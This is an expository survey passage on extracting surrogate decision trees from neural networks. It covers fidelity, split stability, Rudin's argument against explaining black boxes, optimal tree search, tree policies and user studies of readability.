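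Realistic queries are hard to generate even with the training data. Burger added random noise to records from a US census data set and got impossible values, such as negative capital gains, in 72.9% of the results. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better, at 73.2%. Many people have neither capital gains nor capital losses, and noise makes each of these zeros negative about half the time, so about three quarters of such records have at least one negative value. The Gaussian mixtures of Bastani and colleagues could produce the same kind of error on such data.

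### Fidelity leaf by leaf

An overall score gives most weight to the regions that contain the most test inputs. Burger trained a network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points and fitted a logistic model, a simple classifier with a straight boundary, around each of 50 points near the network's boundary. Over the whole neighbourhood of a point, the mean squared disagreement was 0.054 and the skill was 0.74. Within 0.3 of the point, disagreement was 0.109 and skill was 0.26. Only about 4% of the test inputs fell that close, so the poor fit near the point the logistic model was meant to explain hardly affected the overall score.

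A tree divides the inputs into regions, so one can report the fidelity of each leaf, as State and colleagues do. The class proportions among the examples used to grow the tree tend to overstate a leaf's fidelity, because CART chose its splits to make those proportions extreme. Measuring fidelity on new inputs avoids this problem, but each leaf needs enough of them. If the network agrees with a leaf on 36 of 40 new inputs, the estimate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 77% to 96%. The network can label as many more inputs as the estimate requires, provided those inputs are realistic.

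*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting coverage (the share of test cases where a local surrogate fits acceptably) and flagging regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. A bank using a surrogate tree could set a minimum fidelity of 90% per leaf and withhold the tree's explanation from applicants who reach a leaf that falls short of that minimum. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) points out that a surrogate may match the model well for one group of people and badly for another, so a surrogate that looks faithful can also conceal unfair treatment.

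### Why greedy splits flip

Suppose at some node the best split on age lowers impurity by 0.080 and the best split on income lowers it by 0.079. CART estimates both numbers from a sample, so another sample may put income first. The two branches would then contain different applicants, which can change every split below. The two trees may still match the network equally well, because the age and income splits were almost equally good. This is one reason trees extracted from the same diabetes model shared only about half to two thirds of their splits.

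With a teacher to label new inputs, one can keep sampling until the choice is clear. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, do this with a statistical test at every node:

1. Generate n inputs that reach the node, label them with the teacher and find the best split.
2. For each rival split, estimate the probability p that it would win on a fresh sample of the same size.
3. Add up these probabilities. If the total is below a chosen limit α, accept the best split.
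4. Otherwise generate more inputs and repeat, up to a maximum number.

The test relies on the fact that the random error in the difference between two splits shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For a single rival, the required sample is therefore about

n × (z_α / z_p)²,

where z_p is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. If a rival would win 30% of the time with 1,000 inputs and the limit is 10%, this gives 1,000 × (1.28/0.52)², or about 6,000 inputs. Halving the true difference between the two splits quadruples the number.

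Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest on simulated data with five features, then extracted 100 five-layer trees from it at each of three limits on the number of inputs per node (10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000). The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of new inputs at every limit, but all 100 had the same structure only at the limit of 1,000,000. Fidelity therefore did not show whether the structure was reproducible.

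On real data, the extracted tree still varied somewhat between runs, even with large samples. Zhou and colleagues extracted trees from a forest that diagnosed severe depression from 88 questions, using answers from 836 people and up to 500,000 generated inputs per split. The most common tree appeared in 86 of 100 runs. It asks at most five questions and agrees with the forest about 90% of the time.

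They note that unstable structure matters less if the tree replaces the teacher model than if it is supposed to explain it, because a replacement tree really does make the decisions, even if chance partly determined its form. Their test also holds the forest fixed. A forest trained on different patients might lead to a different tree, however many inputs one generates.

### Repeating each split

Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, stabilise a tree by repeating the choice of each split. At every node, they draw about 100 new samples and find the best split for each. They keep the feature chosen most often and its most common threshold. They also measure stability by how often the same feature is chosen and how widely its threshold varies.

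They prove that a split converges to the best one as the sample grows, provided that there is a single best split and the sampling is uniform. *Distillation Decision Tree* (Lu and Lee, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives an approximate 95% interval for a threshold on a feature that ranges from a to b:

estimated threshold ± 3(b − a)/(2n).

For ages from 18 to 78, 180 inputs would locate the threshold to within half a year. The formula follows from the chance, about e⁻³ or 5%, that none of n random points falls that close to the best threshold. But it treats the teacher as a function of age alone. In practice the other features vary too, which adds noise, and choosing between features can take far more data, as the half million inputs in the depression study suggest.

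In a simulation with nine splits, the same feature was chosen every time at eight of them and 97% of the time at the other. This was an easy test because there were only two features to choose from.

Repeating every split takes a lot of computation, so Lu and Lee do it only for the few splits near the top that people will read, and grow large ordinary subtrees below them. These subtrees can supply much of the fidelity. In trees extracted from two models of Boston house prices, the readable splits accounted for 74.5% of the total reduction in error when the teacher was a random forest, but only 26.3% when it was a support vector machine. In the second case, a fidelity score for the whole tree would be a poor measure of the part that people read.

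The two trees also differed in their most important features, which were social status, number of rooms and air pollution for the forest, and social status, crime and number of rooms for the support vector machine. Lu and Lee consider both interpretations valid and suggest choosing between them according to the client's interests, such as the environment or safety. This is reasonable only if the client wants to know about one of the models. If the client wants to know what affects house prices, their interests don't change the answer, and the disagreement is a reason for caution about both pollution and crime.

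Comparing trees split by split can exaggerate how much they differ, because different tests may divide the data in the same way. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, instead use the Rand index, which is the share of input pairs that both trees put in one leaf or both trees separate. If one tree groups four applicants as {1, 2} and {3, 4} and another as {1, 2, 3} and {4}, they agree on three of the six pairs, so the index is 0.5. But two trees can have an index of 1 and still test different features, if their splits group the sample identically.

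### Testing a feature that the network ignores

Suppose a bank's network approves applicants who own a home and ignores whether they have home insurance. Almost all applicants have both or neither:

| Owns a home | Has home insurance | Share of applicants | Network | Tree that tests insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 49.5% | Approve | Approve |
| No | No | 49.5% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Yes | No | 0.5% | Approve | Refuse |
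| No | Yes | 0.5% | Refuse | Approve |

A tree whose only test is for insurance has a fidelity of 99%, overall and at each leaf. CART could easily grow this tree from a small sample, because there is a 67% chance (0.99⁴⁰) that the two features never differ among 40 applicants. Both splits then fit the sample perfectly, and CART has to choose between them arbitrarily. An applicant who buys insurance after reading the tree will still be refused.

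More data would resolve this tie, but it would not resolve every case. If the network uses income minus debt payments, a tree with single-feature tests can approximate that difference only in steps. When savings closely track the difference, one threshold on savings may match the network better than any threshold on income or debt. CART will then split on savings however large the sample is, even if the network ignores savings.

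Agreement on every possible input would rule out the insurance tree, but it is very hard to verify. Vidal and Ferry point out that deciding whether a single tree is equivalent to an ensemble of trees is already NP-hard.

A simpler check is to sample the two features independently. Each row of the table then gets a quarter of the inputs, and the insurance tree's fidelity falls to 50%. TREPAN samples this way, and its unrealistic applicants are useful here because they separate features that always occur together in real data. But on the telephone task, such inputs lowered fidelity on real cases. Growing the tree on realistic inputs and using the unrealistic ones only to test it avoids this conflict.

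### Intervening on the teacher

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) distinguishes two ways to test an explanation. One measures how well it reproduces the model's outputs, and the other changes the inputs it marks as important and observes the effect. For a tree, one can take the inputs that reach a node, move only the feature tested there across its threshold, and count how often the tree's output changes and how often the network's does. In the bank example, switching insurance on or off always changes the tree's decision but never changes the network's.

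Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, compared how closely language models agree in their answers and in how those answers depend on the text. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded how strongly each model favoured one answer. They then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how much that preference changed. Across pairs of models, the median R² was 0.718 for the answers and 0.451 for the effects of removing sentences. Models that agree on an answer can therefore depend on different parts of the text.

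None of these models was trained to imitate another, so the figures do not apply to surrogate trees. Part of the gap also comes from pooling "yes" and "no" questions. For one pair of models, agreement on the answers was 0.66 overall but only 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups. On questions that both models answered correctly, the gap reversed. A high pooled score can therefore reflect little more than two models usually choosing the same answer.

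Changing one feature at a time can miss features that a network uses. If a network approves anyone who has either a home or insurance, removing one of them from an applicant who has both does not change the decision, although the network uses both features. The VPN detector may have been such a case, since its performance fell only when Jacobs and colleagues changed long ranges of bytes together. An auditor should also change correlated features as a group before concluding that a network ignores them.

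## Is accuracy lost when a model must be readable?

If a surrogate tree did its network's job equally well, it could replace the network, and nobody would need to check whether the two rely on the same features. On many data sets with meaningful features, such as age or number of past arrests, a carefully optimised small tree is almost as accurate as the best opaque models. On images and text, the gap is still large. How small a tree must be for people to use it reliably is a separate question, but many published surrogates are far larger than any tree that people have used in a study.

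### The case for a trade-off, and Rudin's reply

A large network can reproduce any small tree, so a learner restricted to small trees can't fit the training data better than one that can also use large networks. The restriction may improve accuracy on new data by preventing overfitting, but it lowers accuracy if the true pattern is complicated. Frosst and Hinton's distilled tree made about four times as many errors on MNIST as the network it was distilled from. A CART tree that used word frequencies classified 67% of film reviews correctly, compared with 95% for a language model.

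Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that models must trade accuracy for readability. Rudin argues that on well-prepared structured data with meaningful features, complex classifiers and much simpler ones often show no significant difference in performance. Comparing a 1984 algorithm such as CART with a modern network does not measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring a readable model, because better ways to train readable models now exist. This objection also applies to many of the gaps between trees and networks in earlier sections, which had C4.5 or CART as the baseline.

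Rudin also objects to comparing models on a fixed data set. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Interpreting the results let the team correct the data and drop false assumptions, which improved performance much more than changing the algorithm did.

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, which needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules, found by an algorithm that searches for the best possible list. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The list and COMPAS had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. Longer forms are also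 more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). However, experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it does not show that three rules can match the best network.

### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin's second argument is that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong on some inputs. If a readable tree matched the network on every input, it could replace the network. The exact conversions described earlier aren't counterexamples, because the trees they produce are unreadable.

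A tree that matches the output of its network 90% of the time gives a wrong explanation for one decision in ten. Rudin concludes that people who can't tell which explanations are wrong can trust neither the tree nor the network. A bank that uses a surrogate tree can easily solve part of this problem by running both models on each applicant and withholding the tree's explanation when their outputs differ.

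That doesn't help when the two models give the same outputs for different reasons, which Rudin considers the more important problem. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The bank's tree that tested for home insurance was misleading in the same way.

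The first of two good replies to Rudin is that many networks will be in use whatever researchers recommend, and an auditor rarely gets to choose the model. Rudin proposes banning opaque models for some high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate readable one exists, or at least making organisations report how accurate readable models are. Without such rules, someone still has to find the faults in deployed networks, and the trees for the diabetes and VPN models helped to do that. Rudin partly concedes this, writing that even a separate explanation would have revealed the fault in a network that had learned to recognise the word "portable", which indicates the type of machine, on X-ray images.

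The second reply is that a teacher network can help train a better tree, which then replaces the network. The tree makes the predictions itself, so there is no other model for it to misrepresent. This is worthwhile only if the tree is better than one trained directly by the best available method.

### Searching for the best small tree

An optimal tree minimises

share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of leaves

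over all possible trees, often up to a maximum depth. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. CART never considers this total. Rudin warns that greedy methods may use 200 conditions where five would be equally accurate.

Finding the optimal tree is NP-hard, but a method called branch and bound often makes it feasible. It divides the possible trees into groups and calculates a lower limit on the scores in each group, where a lower score is better. If that limit is no better than the score of a tree already found, the algorithm discards the group without examining its individual trees. When no groups remain, the best tree found is provably optimal on the training data.

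*Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) found that optimal methods produce smaller and more accurate trees on average than greedy methods. It attributed much of the advantage to optimising accuracy directly instead of a stand-in such as Gini impurity. The advantage did not shrink with more data, and optimal trees were no more prone to overfitting, but they needed careful tuning.

A teacher can make this search much faster. McTavish, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles*, used a boosted ensemble, a series of small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. It helps in two main ways:

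- It limits the thresholds. A data set with nine features allowed 53,890 different yes-or-no tests, so the search considers only thresholds that the ensemble uses and needs.
- It suggests when to stop. If the ensemble misclassifies 30 of the examples at a node, the search assumes that no subtree will do better and accepts one that does equally well.

The second shortcut can miss the best tree, but the score of the tree it finds is worse by at most the share of training examples that the ensemble gets wrong and the best tree gets right. If there are 20 such examples among 1,000, the score is at most 0.02 worse. An inaccurate ensemble therefore leads to a poor tree, as McTavish and colleagues confirmed.

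With both shortcuts and a limit on depth, the search typically ran 10 to 100 times faster on the COMPAS recidivism data. It took half a second to find a tree with seven leaves, which was right on 68.9% of test cases, and 35 seconds to find one with nine leaves, which was right on 69.6%. The trees were about as accurate as an ensemble of 100 trees, and sometimes more so.

Bigger trees aren't always more accurate. In *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023), CART trees with a depth limit of 20 were less accurate than those with a limit of 4. These were early tests without pruning, so the deeper trees had probably overfitted.

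### Optimal policy trees against VIPER's

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) compared direct optimisation of policies with imitation at the same tree size. Its method, OMDT, needs a complete description of the task, including the probability of every outcome of every action. OMDT solves for how often the policy takes each action in each state, maximising total reward under the constraint that a tree of a given size must choose the actions. A standard solver searches for the best tree and, given enough time, proves that no better one exists.

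The trees had a maximum depth of 3, which allows seven tests and eight leaves. VIPER learned from a teacher that was the best possible policy, with no limit on its size. In the table, a score of 0 matches random actions and 1 matches the teacher. OMDT had a time limit of two hours per task.

| Task | States | VIPER | OMDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory management | 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 grid | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
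| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 grid | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Over all 13 tasks, OMDT did better than VIPER on eight, equally well on three and worse on two. On seven tasks it proved that its tree was the best of that size, and each of those trees scored at least 0.95. Limiting the policy to seven tests therefore loses at most 5% of the possible gain over random actions on these tasks. The loss is less clear where the solver ran out of time. In tic-tac-toe, for example, VIPER found a much better tree of the same size than OMDT did.

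One reason VIPER lost reward was that it used leaves on states its own tree rarely reached. In the frozen lake task, an agent crosses slippery ice to reach a goal without falling into holes. The teacher often passes through the right side of the 12 × 12 grid, so VIPER used some of its eight leaves to copy what the teacher does there. The small tree rarely goes there itself, and it had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left. OMDT used its leaves for the states its own policy reaches.

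XOR is a two-feature version of the parity problem, where no single split looks useful. A tree of depth 3 can copy the teacher perfectly on this task, so VIPER's low score must come from CART's greedy growth, not from imitation itself. An optimal tree learner would fix this problem, but not the one in the frozen lake task.

Copying the teacher exactly avoids the loss of accuracy but makes the tree larger. On a navigation task, a tool that reproduces the best policy in full built a tree with 68 tests, while OMDT got the same score with seven.

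OMDT is practical only for small tasks with known rules, whereas VIPER needs only a simulator. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to train a tree policy directly with the help of a network. At each step, the network can either act or, for a small penalty, check whether a feature exceeds a threshold. It chooses its next move using only the results of its checks so far, so it treats all states with the same results alike. Its policy is therefore exactly a tree, and converting it loses no accuracy. In some of the paper's experiments, these trees outperformed trees fitted to an already trained network.

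### Whether a teacher still helps

The clearest test of whether a teacher network helps would be to train an optimal tree learner once on the true labels and once on the network's outputs, then compare trees of equal size. The most recent experiments don't make that comparison, but they suggest that a teacher should help when labeled examples are scarce. A teacher can make up for that shortage, which optimal search can't do even though it removes the errors of greedy growth.

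In *From Prompts to Trees* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026), the teacher is a language model trained on text about the subject. Given only the names and types of the features, it proposes rules such as "age is at least 20" and rates its confidence in each. An algorithm then builds a tree of depth 3 or 4, choosing rules first by confidence and then by how well they separate a few labeled examples. Finally, the language model reviews each leaf and can change the leaf's prediction.

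With two labeled examples per class, these trees averaged 75.3% accuracy on eight data sets, compared with 63.7% for CART. The advantage generally shrank as the number of labels grew:

| Data set | Labeled examples | CART | Tree from language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery | 6 | 60.2% | 76.2% |
| Nursery | 48 | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Diabetes | 4 | 54.6% | 76.4% |
| Diabetes | 32 | 68.6% | 77.0% |
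| Spam | 4 | 72.3% | 81.1% |
| Spam | 32 | 75.7% | 84.3% |

On spam, the gap did not close, perhaps because 32 examples are still very few. On Nursery, logistic regression without a teacher reached 85.5% with 48 examples, slightly more than the tree. These public data sets may also have been in the language model's training data. Qiu and colleagues tried to limit this risk by repeating one of their preliminary tests on six newer data sets.

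*Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) distills large pretrained networks for tabular data into boosted ensembles of trees. The ensembles kept the networks' calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies) reasonably well, but people can't read an ensemble the way they can read a single small tree.

### A parallel from logic networks

Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, tested a different readable student, the logic network, on 20 tabular data sets. A logic network turns each feature into yes-or-no tests, combines the results in pairs with operations such as "and" and "or", and counts the votes for each class. One of their networks for hepatitis C uses four features and classified a patient as ill by eight votes to seven. A reader can trace each vote back to a blood test.

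Training uses smooth versions of the operations, as in a soft tree, and the learning signal fades as it passes back through the layers. Suh and Jha hoped that soft targets would strengthen this signal. They tried four ways of using a teacher, and the table shows the best result for each of five data sets. Accuracy is the mean of the per-class accuracies.

| Data set | Teacher | Logic network alone | Best with teacher | Share of gap closed |
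|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 79.3% | 59.4% | 74.9% | 78% |
| Heart | 83.8% | 79.7% | 86.6% | over 100% |
| Letter | 97.0% | 72.6% | 75.5% | 12% |
| PDAC | 83.7% | 56.4% | 56.8% | 1.5% |
| Stroke | 94.9% | 77.3% | 75.4% | none |

The gain of over 15 points on Liver is the largest and not typical. Choosing the best of four methods for each data set after seeing the test results also makes distillation look better than it is. The method with the highest average accuracy, a search over 25 combinations of teacher weight and temperature, gained an average of 0.9 points across all 20 data sets, but only 0.2 points when Liver is excluded.

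The results are also relevant to Rudin's claim about structured data. Without a teacher, the logic network was within three points of the ordinary network on six of the 20 data sets, including COMPAS and credit fraud, but more than ten points behind on seven. Logic networks are hard to train, so those seven gaps don't prove that readability reduced accuracy. On Liver, the improved model had the same architecture settings as the original, so most of the original's accuracy gap was probably due to a training failure. The large gaps on Letter and PDAC could have the same cause, or those tasks may need a more complicated model.

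### Why a simple model is often among the good ones

Rudin explains why models that are both accurate and readable might be common. Rudin uses the term "Rashomon set" for all the models whose accuracy on a given data set is close to the best. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes some simple models. Vidal and Ferry conclude that in practice one should ask which of the accurate models to choose rather than which is the most accurate.

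Noise and limited data both enlarge the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. Whether someone is arrested again, for example, depends on many things that no database records, so even the best model is often wrong and many others come close to it. With 1,000 test cases and an accuracy of about 70%, the margin of error is almost 3 percentage points either way. The difference in accuracy between a nine-leaf tree and a large ensemble can easily fall within that margin.

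This argument is about what is likely, and Rudin presents it as a theory. It can fail even on tabular data, because no small axis-aligned tree is accurate on 20-bit parity.

The argument is much weaker for images. People agree on nearly every label, so networks can reach 99% accuracy, and a model has to capture fine distinctions to come close. A small tree of pixel tests can't do this, because a single pixel contains little information about what the image shows. Text has a similar problem, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it.

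Rudin accepts that sparsity in pixels makes no sense and recommends networks that compare parts of an image with stored prototypes. These can be about as accurate as ordinary networks, but people believed a prototype tree's wrong predictions almost as often as its correct ones. *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs* (2019) instead builds trees on concepts found inside an image network. A shallow tree scored 91.3% on a collection of natural images, about the same as deeper trees. But the network still detects the concepts, so only the last step is readable, as in a Neural-Backed Decision Tree.

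### How people cope with trees

Researchers often cite limits on human memory to justify small trees. Rudin mentions seven items, plus or minus two, and *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* uses a range of five to nine for the length of an explanation. Tests with people show that factors besides size also matter.

How accurately people can use a tree depends partly on whether they can see it at the time. In *Interactive Summarization and Exploration of Top Aggregate Query Answers* (2018), people classified records using patterns from a tree of depth 7, with ten leaves for the positive class. They were accurate with the patterns in front of them, but much less so from memory. They were also slower than people who used the study's proposed summaries.

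How readable a tree is also depends on the reader's experience. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) tested 231 people on predicting what a simulated agent would do. Trees led to more correct predictions than text did, although people found one version of the text more useful. Among people with little experience of computer science, that version led to better predictions than the tree. In the interviews for *EUCA* (2021), some people found even a tree with two features and two layers too much like a computer program, while others called trees the most logical kind of explanation.

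These studies compare trees with other formats, so they don't show how quickly errors increase as a tree grows. The students who read the 31-node diabetes tree had a background in machine learning, so their good results may not apply to loan officers or patients.

### Explanations that people can edit

*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 43 people, mostly without technical training, could predict a network's decisions from trees with at most four levels and 16 leaves. One group could only read the tree, a second wrote and edited the rules themselves, and a third did so with automatic suggestions.

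The edits changed the model itself. The system, CoExplain, converts a person's tree into an equivalent network, with two units for each test and others that combine the tests along each path. It can then improve the network by gradient descent and extract a new tree with CART. A penalty discourages large changes to the person's tree. The table shows the share of the network's decisions that people predicted correctly.

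| Task | Reading only, tree hidden | Reading only, tree shown | Own rules, tree shown | Own rules with suggestions, tree shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6% | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| House price | 61.6% | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Heart disease | 60.5% | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |

The trees agreed with the networks on about 97% of cases, so someone who followed a tree perfectly would have been right about that often. People who could see only the tree were wrong on 23% to 38% of cases, so most of their errors must have come from how they used the tree, not from where it differed from the network. Seeing the tree hardly helped people on house prices.

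The reading group had a harder task than the other two groups. Chen and colleagues taught everyone a set of guideline rules, then gave the reading group a network trained on data that followed a different pattern. People in the other two groups predicted the outputs of a model based on their own rules. So the study doesn't show that editing makes people better at understanding an existing network, which is what an auditor needs to do.

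Editing lowered accuracy on data like those used to train the original network, from 78.9% for the unedited model to 59.8% for manually edited models and 69.9% for those edited with suggestions. On data that matched the guideline rules, editing raised accuracy from 49.5% to 71.4% and 75.7%, respectively. Editing therefore helps if people know of errors in the training data, and does harm if they are mistaken. In an earlier study with 14 people, most preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones.

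### Published trees are often much larger

The table compares trees from these studies with others described earlier. It counts all nodes, including leaves.

| Tree | Nodes |
|---|---|
| Optimal trees for recidivism | 13 and 17 |
| OMDT policies | at most 15 |
| Diabetes tree read by students | 31 |
| Trees in the editing study | at most 31 |
| Power-grid controller | 199 |
| Soft tree for handwritten digits | 511 |
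| VIPER's perfect Pong player | 769 |
| Heartbleed detector, before pruning | 899 |
| Controller for one drone | about 3,600 |

The optimal trees are smaller than those people have handled in studies, while the larger surrogates have 6 to more than 100 times as many nodes. The soft tree is also harder to read than its node count suggests, because its tests are oblique.

A large tree can still give short explanations, as Rudin points out, because each decision follows only one path. Several people in the *EUCA* interviews wanted to see only the branch that applied to their case. But a path in the drone controller can have 15 tests, well above the suggested limit of five to nine. And someone looking for faults has to know what the tree does in cases that haven't come up yet, which a single path can't show.
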